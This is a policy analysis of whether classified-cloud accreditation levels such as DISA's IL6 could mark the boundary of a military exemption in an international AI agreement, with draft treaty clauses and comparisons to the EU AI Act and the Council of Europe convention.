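# Classified-cloud accreditation levels as a boundary for military exemptions in AI agreements

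## AI agreements, military exemptions and classified clouds

On 1 May 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies to run their AI on its classified networks. The eight are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The networks are labelled by security level. Impact Level 6 (IL6) is for information up to Secret, and Impact Level 7 (IL7) is a semi-official label for networks above that. Most of these companies also sell AI or computing to civilians. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Google makes Gemini, and Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle rent data-centre capacity to businesses. Reflection is a start-up making open-source AI, according to *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026).

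That overlap matters to anyone drafting an international agreement on AI. States often want their armed forces exempt from such agreements, and an agreement that exempts them needs some way to tell a military AI system from a civilian one. One option is to count a running model as military if it runs in a cloud (a pool of data-centre computers that customers use over a network) accredited for classified work, and as civilian otherwise. Accreditation here means a government's formal decision that a computing service is secure enough for information of a given sensitivity.

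The May announcement described plans more than deployments. The first press release listed seven companies, and Oracle joined hours later. A Pentagon spokesperson said some of the companies had contracts while others were still settling the details, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* reported that it was unclear whether all eight yet had authority to work on the classified networks.

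Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon was using commercial frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, on both classified and unclassified systems. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that users of Maven, a military system from the software company Palantir, had tried newer versions of ChatGPT and preferred them to the Anthropic models they had before.

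The department's main unclassified AI tool is GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025 with Gemini. More than 1.3 million people in the department had used it by May. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that by the end of August the Pentagon had added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, in a rollout meant for three million military and civilian workers. The department also intends to extend the platform beyond unclassified use. In an interview quoted in Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, Andrew Mapes, one of the department's senior AI officials, spoke of extending it to IL6 and IL7.

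### Weights and instances

An AI model of this kind is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights. A program splits a text into small pieces, turns them into numbers and combines these with the weights, layer after layer, to predict what comes next. If *w* stands for the weights and *x* for the text so far, the model is a function *f*(*x*; *w*) that returns a probability for every piece of text that could follow. It writes by picking a piece, adding it to *x* and repeating the process.

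Training is the search for a good *w*, starting from random numbers. A cluster of computers runs examples through the model, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Training the largest models takes a great many specialised chips weeks or months, which makes it the most conspicuous step in a model's life cycle and an obvious one for an agreement to limit.

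Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specialized set of examples. A company might fine-tune a general model on military reports so that it handles the vocabulary or stops refusing questions about munitions. This produces a new file of weights, usually similar to the old one. Inference is the use of the finished model to generate answers to the text it is given, without changing the weights.

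Inference reads a model's weights without changing them, and the weights can be copied to other machines. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A copy in a second data centre is bit-for-bit identical, and both copies can run at the same time, each serving thousands of people, with no link between them. One of them may be in a building with no internet connection. Somebody has to bring the file in, but the model then computes exactly what it computed outside.

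An instance is one running deployment of a model, with particular weights, machines, filters, tools and users. A US official's complaint to Vincent shows how much a model's surroundings matter. The official said that he or she could do at home in 20 minutes, with a paid subscription to Anthropic's model Claude, what took four hours on government systems. The official also complained of being unable to build agents (set-ups in which a model carries out a chain of actions by itself) on GenAI.mil or to use the platform inside an inbox. Other users evidently had more success with agents, since the War Department had counted hundreds of thousands of them on the platform by May. The different models available in the two places may explain some of the gap, but the official was complaining about the connections around them.

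Restrictions can also apply to an instance. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* includes a limitation that the department understands to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring of US persons. This limitation restricts what people may do with a running system and does not change the weights.

Vincent's article refers to "military-tuned" models, and the Pentagon's ChatGPT and Grok are supposed to be special versions. Either term could mean new weights, made by fine-tuning, or the commercial weights with different instructions and filters. A treaty would have to treat these as different cases, but an outsider cannot tell from the name which one applies.

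### What states have agreed so far

As of early December 2026, no agreement in force limits the development of frontier AI. The closest are a European-led convention that has not taken effect and a set of understandings between the United States and China.

In September the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to open a communication channel for serious incidents, neither of which restricts AI training. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) It was not clear what sort of incident would justify using the channel (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The dialogue was to include sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

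President Trump and President Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump said afterwards that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" and that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. He also said the same day that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

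Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite on one point. He said the two leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). This is one side's description of a conversation, given in a television interview. If it is accurate, the restraint covers the use of military AI but not its development. It is the most concrete restraint the two governments have discussed, and because it applies only to military systems, a clause exempting those systems would remove it entirely.

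The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a binding treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not cover national defence. It takes effect three months or a little more after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but does not count towards the three because it is not a member state.

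In October, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories to the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan but not China, and one ratification, by the European Union. Even if enough other signatories had ratified the convention that autumn, it could not have entered into force before 2027.

The agreement that would contain a military exemption from limits on frontier AI does not yet exist. This is a reason to consider the exemption's wording early, because once states have deployed systems that a particular wording would restrict or exempt, they will argue about the wording with those systems in mind.

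### Why armed forces ask to stay outside

Secrecy is the most familiar reason for exempting military AI. A government that lets foreigners examine its military AI may show them what its forces can do, what they are watching and where its defences are weak. It must also consider whether its rival is keeping the same promise. It could lose a war if the rival cheats on rules for air defence, whereas cheating on rules for customer-service chatbots would matter little. In the interview in which he described the understanding with Xi, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

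Governments also want to decide for themselves how their forces use a tool, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic illustrates how strongly. Anthropic wanted contract terms to keep its models out of certain applications connected with mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon replied that defence software must be available for "all lawful purposes" and, when the talks failed, designated the company a supply chain risk. The two are now in court, and Michael estimates that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other suppliers by September.

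A government may accept limits from a rival that it would never accept from a supplier, if the rival accepts the same limits in return. The understanding on human involvement would be an example, if Bessent has described it correctly. But the quarrel gives little reason to expect the United States to sign a broad agreement that covers its classified systems.

The major military powers may then refuse to sign any agreement that lacks an exemption. But an exemption for systems such as Maven would leave out some of the uses that people most want rules for. *Drawing the Line* (2026), Fudan University's analysis of where the limits on American military AI lie, includes remarks by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer that US forces used Maven in strikes on some 13,000 targets in Iran over 38 days. An agreement without the exemption might govern those uses no better, since the major military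 powers would not be in it, but this argument supports only an exemption that stays small.

A military exemption needs a boundary to stay small. Without one, a government could declare a model military as soon as someone asked to inspect it, and a company with a modest defence contract could claim the exemption for its whole business. Negotiators of older arms agreements could base limits on physical objects, such as missile launchers or submarines, but AI gives them much less to identify. Fudan University's analysts observe that a conventional weapon has a physical platform, a procurement contract and a testing standard, whereas generative AI can enter a military system through a plug-in, an interface or an embedded module. The buyer may never list it as a weapon, even if it has considerable influence over who gets hit.

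### The environment test

Under the environment test, an instance counts as military if and only if it runs in an environment accredited for classified information.

The May announcement shows why somemight want such a rule. The department wrote that the companies' AI would serve "warfighting, intelligence, and enterprise operations". Enterprise operations are roughly the running of the organisation, so the list covers close to everything a defence ministry does. Federal News Network noted that it was unclear how the department planned to use the new tools. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon adviser, told DefenseScoop that the models could ease a great deal of paperwork, such as filling out rigid forms and formatting talking points. A drafter who wanted to sort these deployments by purpose would have to decide whether paperwork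 counts as military when an officer does it, and would have very little evidence on harder cases. The department did, however, publish which networks the models were for.

The test therefore relies on a label that already exists. The United States accredits computing environments to protect its own secrets and would do so without a treaty, so nobody has to negotiate a new definition of "military". The label also attaches to particular data centres and the machines in them, which are easier to track than a file or a plan. Applying it doesn't require judging anyone's intentions, which is difficult because a purpose can change overnight without any outward sign and officials can describe it differently depending on who is asking. At least the government that granted the accreditation can answer yes or no when asked whether a given environment holds it.

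The main objection to using accreditation levels as the boundary is that the same model weights are deployed on both sides of it, so it does not separate military models from civilian ones.

The environment test is a hypothetical proposal, constructed by supposing that a treaty used existing security labels. It is not a government's negotiating position. Writers on military AI have tended to look for the limits elsewhere. Fudan University's analysts find them in the law, the terms of procurement contracts, and the policies that AI companies set for their own models. They come closest to the environment test when they discuss the eight agreements. They argue that with so many suppliers, no single company can enforce its own policy, so the effective constraints shift towards procurement terms, operational requirements and the rules for access to classified networks. But they do not use those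 networks to define what is military. They treat IL6 and IL7 mainly as places where outsiders, including some members of Congress, struggle to find out how a model is being used.

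## What an accreditation level certifies

An Impact Level describes how well a cloud protects the information inside it. The official text is the *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which provides much of the Pentagon's shared computing, wrote it for companies that want to sell cloud services to the department. The 30 January 2025 release appears to be the current one, although DISA published a newer release of a companion document, the *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Operating System Security Requirements Guide* (2025), that August.

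The scale has four levels, numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6, because the department merged levels 1 and 3 of an earlier scheme into their neighbours. The level a system needs depends on how sensitive its information is and how much harm would follow if that information were leaked, tampered with or made unavailable. DISA describes the potential adverse effect as "limited" at IL2 and as "serious" for unclassified information at every higher level. Information moves up from IL4 to IL5 or IL6 mainly because it belongs to a different legal category.

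Controlled unclassified information is unclassified government information that a law or policy requires or allows agencies to safeguard. NIPRNet is the department's main unclassified network, and SIPRNet is its network for Secret material. A cloud's customers, called tenants, can be separated virtually, by software on shared machines, or physically, by using different machines.

| Level | Information | Possible customers | Connection | Separation |
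|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information and some non-public information of low sensitivity | Anyone the provider wants to sell to | Internet | Nothing beyond the ordinary federal baseline |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information and other non-public mission data | Federal, state, local and tribal governments and companies supporting them; in some cases other companies | For NIPRNet users, a guarded private link; for others, their own private links or the internet | Strong virtual separation |
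| IL5 | Controlled information needing more protection; unclassified national security systems | Federal agencies, and contractors running systems for them | As at IL4 | Physical separation from tenants outside the federal government; virtual separation among federal tenants |
| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret; some non-public unclassified information | Federal agencies on Secret networks, and contractors running Secret systems for the department | Private SIPRNet connections or other approved circuits | Dedicated, closed infrastructure in facilities approved for classified work; virtual separation among federal tenants |

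An IL2 cloud is an ordinary commercial cloud that FedRAMP, the federal government's general programme for checking the security of cloud services, has approved at the moderate level or higher. DISA then treats it as authorized at IL2 without writing a separate decision. The Pentagon's public web pages can share a server with a retailer's stock records, and the provider's staff may be of any nationality.

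At IL4, staff with access must be US citizens, US nationals or other "US persons", a group that includes permanent residents. More important for a treaty, IL4 allows mission data that directly supports military or contingency operations, as long as the data is unclassified. A system that helps run such an operation can therefore be hosted in a cloud that also serves a state government, and it would count as civilian under the environment test.

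DISA's rules for IL5 are not entirely consistent. A general passage on separation allows the department's unclassified clouds, including IL5, to rely on logical (virtual) separation from other customers, but the specific list for IL5 requires physical separation from tenants outside the federal government. A note marks the section as under review. Google has held an IL5 authorization since 2022. According to Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization*, the company isolates these customers with software and doesn't use physical infrastructure distinct from its public-cloud data centres. If a treaty moved its line down from IL6 to IL5, the boundary in Google's case would exist largely in software, and an inspector could not locate it by physically inspecting the site.

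These definitions don't depend on what a system is for. A repair schedule and a strike plan go into the same cloud if both are Secret. Under the executive order on classification, information is Secret if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause serious damage to national security. Diplomatic cables and intelligence about a foreign economy can meet that standard, as can military plans.

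"Mission owners", the programme managers responsible for particular systems, categorise their information and then select a cloud service with the right authorization, as DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide Overview* (2025) instructs. They may put an ordinary unclassified system at IL5 for extra protection. IL6 also accepts unclassified information whose disclosure would do serious harm, so a system in an IL6 cloud doesn't necessarily handle anything classified.

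### Provisional authorization and authority to operate

A Pentagon office that wants to use a commercial cloud for sensitive work relies on two approvals from different officials. DISA gives the cloud service a provisional authorization (PA) if it judges the service secure enough for information at a given Impact Level. The office's own part of the department then gives the office's system an authority to operate (ATO), accepting the risk of running that system with that information on that cloud.

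Suppose an Air Force office wants a language model to search Secret maintenance reports. An outside assessor has examined the cloud against a long list of security controls, DISA's specialists have reviewed the findings, and DISA's authorizing official has signed the PA. The office therefore documents only the parts under its own control, such as user accounts, access rules and the application built around the model. An Air Force official reads both sets of papers and decides whether to grant the ATO. For a system at IL6, the office must also get DISA's approval to connect to SIPRNet.

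These steps make phrases such as "cleared for IL6" ambiguous, because a company can have a contract, a PA for its service, or customers with ATOs without having the other two. In May, DefenseScoop reported doubt about whether all eight companies had authority to work on classified networks. A signed contract does not settle that kind of doubt.

Assessors examine who can reach the data and what happens if something goes wrong. They check encryption keys, background checks on the provider's staff, defences at the edge of the network, and incident reporting. DISA defines the provisional authorization (PA) as an acknowledgement of risk, based on an evaluation of the service and the danger it could introduce to the department's networks. A dangerous model could run in an authorized cloud without affecting the PA, so parties to a treaty concerned with what models can do would learn almost nothing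 relevant from it.

The PA attaches to a service offering. DISA does not grant it to a company as a whole, and doesn't grant it to a building. Amazon Web Services (AWS) is a convenient example. According to AWS's *Department of Defense Cloud Service Provider Security Requirements Guide*, its ordinary eastern and western US regions hold IL2, its separate GovCloud holds IL2, IL4 and IL5, and its Secret Region holds IL6. (A region, in this trade, is a group of data centres in one part of the country.)

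Even within a region, IL6 authorization applies to individual services, such as a database or a tool for running AI models. AWS has announced authorizations for its Secret Region in batches, including one of 15 additional services. It also tells customers that each mission owner may evaluate and accept the risk of using other services. The region may therefore be running services that DISA has not authorized there.

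If one company sells a finished application that runs on another company's cloud infrastructure, the application inherits the infrastructure's security controls, but DISA still requires it to have its own PA. An AI developer that sold its model as a finished service on another company's IL6 cloud would therefore need a PA for that service. If a mission owner instead rented bare machines in the same cloud and installed the weights there, the ATO would cover the model. The weights and machines could be identical in both cases, so a treaty that used the term "IL6-authorized model" would have to specify which approval it refers to.

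DISA can revoke a PA if the provider loses its FedRAMP approval or stops meeting its security duties, and a service built on another company's cloud may lose its PA if that cloud loses its own. Providers therefore undergo annual assessments and monthly vulnerability scans, and a planned change of ownership triggers a review. DISA calls revocation an extreme measure and says it would first work with the company on the problem. But if a treaty followed the PA strictly, a neglected security fault could turn a military instance into a civilian one even though the same soldiers were still using the same model for the same task.

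A rule tied to the PA would also fail to cover a good deal of classified computing. When the department owns a cloud on its own premises, including small installations near the fighting (the "tactical edge"), the cloud receives an ATO. It needs a PA only if other parts of the department will share it, and in some cases the ATO can substitute for a PA. Dedicated hardware that an organisation runs for itself is not a cloud service under DISA's definitions. To cover a classified server on a military base, the exemption would have to refer to accreditation for classified information in general, because "holds an IL6 provisional authorization" would exclude the server.

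### Inside an IL6 cloud

At IL6, DISA requires dedicated infrastructure in facilities approved for processing classified information at the relevant level or higher. This includes the servers, the storage, the network connecting them and the systems the provider uses to manage them. The cloud must form a closed, self-contained enclave on the Secret side, with the management systems inside it. At IL4 and IL5, the provider may manage the government's service from a system that has some connection to its corporate network and the internet.

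DISA allows IL6 clouds both on department property and in contractors' facilities. It also recognises a "virtually on-premises" arrangement, in which the department extends its network and security perimeter around equipment in a commercial data centre. The protected space can be a room, a cage or, at minimum, a set of locked cabinets, though classified equipment may need stronger physical protection. Classified servers and ordinary customers' servers can therefore be on opposite sides of an interior wall. If a treaty counted the whole data centre as military, it would exempt the ordinary customers' servers too.

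An IL6 cloud can also serve customers outside the armed forces. DISA allows federal agencies on Secret networks to be tenants, and gives a cloud shared with the State Department as an example of a federal community cloud. Federal tenants need only virtual separation, so a diplomatic application and a targeting application could run on the same physical server. Contractors operating Secret systems for the Defense Department may also be customers, and with approval may use the cloud for their own general storage of Secret defence information. Tenants outside these groups, such as state governments or the public, must be on physically separate infrastructure.

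A "closed" enclave controls who may enter and by which route, but its traffic may still cross public networks. A cable leading out of the building is therefore not in itself a violation. To reach an IL6 cloud in a commercial facility, the department extends SIPRNet over commercial carriers' lines, with approved encryption. DISA also allows users with "executive travel kits" to connect over the internet through approved gateways.

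People with access to the systems or the information must be US citizens who have passed a background investigation. The company also needs a facility clearance, and its senior management needs clearances. A company cannot get a facility clearance without a contract involving classified work, and it cannot get an IL6 PA without the clearance. DISA therefore says that a company with no cleared cloud already in place cannot get a PA before the contract. For a treaty drafter, one advantage of this requirement is that a company cannot put its own models into the military category merely by building a secure room, because some part of the federal government must also want them there.

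The part of the guide most relevant to the environment test is DISA's expectation that an IL6 cloud's infrastructure will be "an exact or close copy" of the provider's commercial offering. DISA still does not count an IL6 cloud as "commercially available", because of the contract requirement and the dedicated equipment. In *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, Microsoft likewise describes its Secret cloud as built on the same principles and architecture as its commercial one.

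One stated purpose of the department's cloud policy is to move applications out of its own data centres and into cheaper commodity services. A design made only for the military would lose much of the saving, so the department has a reason to want copies of civilian systems. As well as the model weights, the servers, storage software and tools for running a model may all match their civilian counterparts. The accreditation is a record of differences in location, connections, staff and security controls.

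### Above Secret

DISA's guide covers information only up to Secret. Missions at higher classifications follow other department policies, and for clouds at those levels DISA refers users to the intelligence community's approved services.

Intelligence Community Directive 503, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2008, is the main rule for how US intelligence agencies manage the security risks of their information systems. It has the head of an agency, or an official acting for the head, decide whether to accept the risk of operating a system. It also encourages agencies to rely on each other's assessments, so that a system approved at one agency doesn't have to start again at the next. The directive sets up a process for these decisions but has no numbered scale like the Impact Levels.

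Agencies draw the detailed controls from a catalogue published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. AWS cites the directive and the fourth revision of that catalogue for its Top Secret cloud, while DISA's guide uses the fifth.

Directive 503 applies to Secret systems as well as Top Secret ones. AWS's Secret cloud, for example, is authorized under both the directive and IL6 because it serves intelligence agencies as well as the Defense Department. A treaty clause that exempted "systems accredited under Directive 503" would therefore cover both levels, but would leave open how to treat a military system above Secret that was approved under another policy.

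The May announcement used the label "IL7", but DISA's published guide has no such level, probably because the scale covers only the clouds DISA is responsible for under that guide. Writers who say "IL7" presumably mean Top Secret, and might also mean Top Secret material with further restrictions, such as sensitive compartmented information, which is intelligence that agencies divide into compartments and show only to people approved for each. The ceiling of IL6 could also change, since DISA writes that only information up to Secret may be there "at this time". Drafters who need to refer to the upper tier would be safer with "information classified above Secret", which at least has a meaning in US law.

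Clouds above Secret also involve a kind of accreditation that applies to a place. A sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) is a sealed room or building that the government has approved for the most closely held intelligence. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to leading laboratories, plans to install its platform in SCIF-accredited data centres. Leidos, a defence contractor, will handle accreditation and security architecture. Approval of the room does not cover the computers in it, so a treaty whose only test was whether an instance ran in an "accredited facility" might exempt a system that no official had yet authorized to operate.

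### National security systems

US law has a category that looks closer to what a military exemption needs. Section 3552 of title 44 of the US Code defines a national security system (NSS) as an information system used or operated by a federal agency, or by a contractor or other organisation on its behalf, that meets at least one of two criteria.

A system can qualify by its function, operation or use if this involves intelligence activities, cryptologic activities related to national security, the command and control of military forces, or equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. It also qualifies if it is critical to directly fulfilling a military or intelligence mission. This last ground excludes routine administrative and business applications, such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management.

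The other way a system can qualify is through secrecy, when the government protects it at all times under the procedures for information classified in the interest of national defence or foreign policy. The exception for routine administration does not apply in this case, so a payroll system that the government always protects as classified is an NSS, even though it is not a weapon.

A government system is a national security system (NSS) if it has a military or intelligence function, handles classified information, or both. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) requires any NSS in the cloud to be at Impact Level 5 (IL5) or higher. Classified systems up to Secret go to IL6. Systems that have a military or intelligence function but no classified information can stay at IL5.

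The environment test therefore follows *C* fairly closely but leaves out the rest of *F*. No Impact Level matches the legal category exactly. An unclassified command system is a national security system under the statute, but the test counts it as civilian. Lowering the line to IL5 would include that system, but also systems outside both sets, because owners of other controlled information may choose IL5 for its extra security.

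### The clouds that hold these labels

AWS has the longest published record. AWS's *Amazon to launch second Secret Cloud Region in 2025* gives the history of its four classified regions, beginning with Top Secret-East in 2014. Defense One's *Amazon Offers 2nd Air-Gapped Cloud For Top-Secret Data* (2021) places that region in northern Virginia. "Air-gapped" means cut off from the internet. AWS opened Secret-West on 22 October 2025 (AWS, 2025). In 2026 it added a service for defence contractors' own classified work (Washington Technology, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*, July 2026).

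| Cloud | Highest classification | Location | Date | Accreditation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Top Secret-East | Top Secret | Northern Virginia | 2014 | Directive 503 | AWS; AWS; Defense One |
| AWS Top Secret-West | Top Secret | More than 1,000 miles from Top Secret-East | 2021 | Directive 503 | AWS |
| AWS Secret Region (Secret-East) | Secret | Undisclosed | November 2017 | IL6 from DISA; Directive 503 | AWS; AWS |
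| AWS Secret-West | Secret | Western United States | October 2025 | Services authorized at IL6 and under Directive 503 | AWS |
| AWS Secret Cloud for Industry | Secret | Within Secret-East | 2026 | IL6 from DISA | Amazon |
| Microsoft Azure Government Secret | Secret | Three regions more than 500 miles apart | In service | IL6 from DISA | Microsoft |
| CoreWeave with Leidos | Classified intelligence and defence work | SCIF-accredited data centres | Plan announced July 2026 | SCIF accreditation for the facilities | Constantin |

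The table is incomplete. Microsoft also has a Top Secret cloud, and Google and Oracle sell air-gapped clouds for classified customers. Google's air-gapped cloud is separate from its service with the IL5 authorization, so here too a treaty inspector could not tell from the company's name alone which rules applied.

Outsiders can learn more about some entries than others. The accrediting authority for the Secret regions is DISA, which issues the IL6 authorization. AWS names the directive and the technical catalogue for its Top Secret regions, but not the agency whose official accepted the risk. Another government could therefore know that the accreditation exists but not whom to ask about it.

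Two clouds could also, for a time, both hold IL6 after being assessed against different requirements, a difference the label doesn't show. Microsoft describes IL6 as covering classified systems that need up to moderate protection of confidentiality and integrity, and presents its own service as the only one authorized at the high level for both. That distinction comes from an older edition of the Defense Department's cloud guide. In the 2025 edition, DISA made high protection the baseline for IL6 and gave existing services until the end of 2025 to meet the updated controls. AWS refers customers to "Version 1, Release 3" of the guide, apparently DISA's *Department of Defense Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* (2017).

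DISA builds its levels on FedRAMP's moderate and high baselines, but in 2026 FedRAMP replaced its low, moderate and high levels with four classes, lettered A to D. It also now calls its approval a certification, to avoid confusion with an agency's authority to operate, according to *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The January 2025 guide still uses the old names.

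This causes little trouble for a Pentagon buyer, because DISA can publish a new release and give providers time to adjust. Changes to DISA's security requirements take effect when it publishes the final text, unless it allows a transition period. Treaty parties, however, usually need each other's consent to change a definition. If they wrote "IL6" into an agreement without specifying an edition or spelling out the requirements, the United States could change the scope of the exemption by revising a technical manual.

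## The environment test as a treaty rule

A treaty doesn't have to mention the American levels. It can describe what an accreditation permits, and DISA can then revise its guide without changing the words of the agreement. Drafted this way, the environment test might read:

> 1. An instance of an AI model is military if and only if it runs in an accredited environment.
> 2. An instance runs where the chips that compute with its weights are located. If those chips are in several environments, the instance is military only if every one of those environments is accredited.
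> 3. An accredited environment is a set of listed machines on which a Party permits the processing of classified information by a written decision then in force.
> 4. Classified information is information that a Party protects by law because its disclosure would harm national defence or foreign relations.
> 5. The instance duties in this Agreement do not bind a Party with respect to a military instance, but the model duties still do.

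An instance duty covers how people use, filter, monitor or report on a running system, while a model duty covers the weights or how a developer made them.

The clause must specify how to count instances. A popular service loads the same weights on many groups of chips and sends each request to whichever group is free. Its provider considers these copies one deployment, and a treaty can count them as one instance as long as they share an environment, filters, tools and users. Copies in different environments have to count as different instances, even if the provider sells them under one name. Otherwise a company could load one copy in a Secret cloud and claim the exemption for all of them.

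A single copy of a model can also run on both sides of the boundary. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip holds part of the model and passes its results on. In theory, an engineer could put half the layers in a Secret cloud and half in a commercial one. Few security officers would allow this, but without the second sentence of paragraph 2, a government could argue that one accredited chip made the whole instance military.

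The word "runs" excludes stored weights and training, which readers might expect the clause to cover. A file of weights on a disk computes nothing, so a stored copy is not an instance and has no status, wherever the disk is. Training is not deployment, so a training run inside a Top Secret region is not exempt under this wording. A drafter who wanted to exempt classified training would have to add a separate provision.

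Paragraph 3 refers to listed machines and to permission to process classified information, so it excludes ordinary equipment in the same building and covers a classified server on a military base. In the American system, that permission is the authority to operate.

The words "only if" make every instance outside an accredited environment civilian. A drafter could delete them to allow other ways to qualify as military, but the rule would then leave more to argue about.

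### Where an instance is

Suppose an American officer in Germany types a question at a Secret terminal. The chips that compute the answer are in the western United States. The developer keeps its master copy of the weights in commercial storage in California, and the system sends its logs to an archive in Virginia. Any of these places could count as the instance's location.

Lawmakers sometimes define a law's scope by who uses the system. Article 2(1) of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), applies to "deployers" (organisations that use AI systems) with an establishment or a location in the Union. This approach suits the regulation of companies, which have addresses, but it would work badly in a military exemption. An AI instance that serves both soldiers and civil servants would change status from one question to the next, and outsiders would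 have to find out who was using it each time.

The weights file is no better as a marker, since identical copies can exist in many places. Logs are worse, because an operator can send them anywhere after the event and so choose the instance's status retroactively.

Chips are bulky and expensive, and each is in one place at a time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) already builds a treaty around them. This draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Inspectors would monitor large groups of chips on site. Owners of smaller groups might have to move their chips into a bigger data centre, but could keep using them remotely. A customer in a country outside the agreement could still rent chips inside it, and the monitoring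 would continue. The user's location makes no difference, and the environment test can adopt the same rule.

If an agreement requires operators to keep records of civilian instances, a government could move the records into a Secret cloud and then refuse to show them. The clause should therefore also require a Party to produce these records wherever it stores them.

Agents need no special rule. If a model in a Secret cloud sends part of its task to a second model in a commercial data centre, the two are separate instances, and each one's status depends on the chips it runs on.

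To move an instance, the provider copies the weights, starts a new instance on other machines, and may or may not stop the old one. Copying two terabytes of weights over a ten-gigabit-per-second link takes about 27 minutes. Crossing an air gap takes longer because someone has to check the file and carry it in. The new instance has the status of its own environment from the moment it starts, and the old one keeps its status until someone turns it off.

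Moving a model to a classified cloud should not cancel duties that have already arisen. If a civilian instance contributes to a serious accident on Monday and the operator restarts the model in a Secret region on Tuesday, the operator should still have to file the accident report.

Scher and colleagues propose requiring 14 days' notice and approval from the treaty's technical body before any planned chip transfer, with faster rules for emergencies. No cloud provider could give two weeks' notice every time it restarted a model. But a treaty could reasonably require notice when a government adds machines to an accredited environment, because that happens much less often.

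Such notice would also cover instances that change status without moving. Officials can accredit machines on which an instance is already running, and under paragraph 3 the instance becomes military on the date they do so. It becomes civilian again if the accreditation lapses. A grace period of perhaps 30 days would prevent a missed security scan from changing an instance's status. The period would need a limit, because otherwise a government could abandon the security controls and keep the exemption.

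### How existing instruments draw the line

The EU's AI Act defines its military exemption by purpose. Article 2(3), as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion covers selling a system as well as using it, and applies "with or without modification", so an army that uses an unmodified commercial product is outside the Act.

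The European Commission's original clause was narrower, covering systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", according to the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022). The final text added defence and national security, and the addition of national security brings in much work that looks like policing. According to an analysis on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, national security and public security are difficult to distinguish in practice.

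The exclusion applies only "where and in so far" as the purpose is exclusively one of those listed. If an agency uses a translation system on both captured documents and ordinary criminal cases, the natural reading is that the Act covers its use on the criminal cases. The same agency that wants the exemption then has to record the purpose of each use.

*Recital 24*, in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Act, gives reasons for the exclusion, including the division of powers between the Union and its member states and the fact that defence policy is subject to public international law. Treaty negotiators can't use the second reason, because their agreement would itself be public international law. If they leave military AI out, they can't assume another body of rules will deal with it.

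*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but seems to have left the military exclusion unchanged. The summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists a delay to the duties for high-risk systems, a ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material, and less paperwork for smaller companies. It does not mention military systems.

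The Council of Europe's AI convention defines its exemptions by subject matter. Article 3 entirely excludes "matters relating to national defence", an exclusion the European Commission (2025) attributes to the Council's own statute. States also needn't apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, but those activities must still respect international human rights law and democratic institutions.

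Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the security provision a "blanket exemption" and notes that it applies to any type of entity carrying out the activity, so a private contractor can benefit. The defence wording is arguably wider, because almost anything a defence ministry does, including recruitment and catering, relates to national defence in some sense. The convention is not yet in force and has no parties that could amend it.

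The United Nations uses a "domain" as the boundary. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI governance. Its preamble says both are "limited to the non-military domain", but the resolution never defines that phrase. The third revision of the draft *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) mentioned "the development or use" of AI for military purposes. The final version dropped those words, which were the only indication of which stages in a system's life the limit covered.

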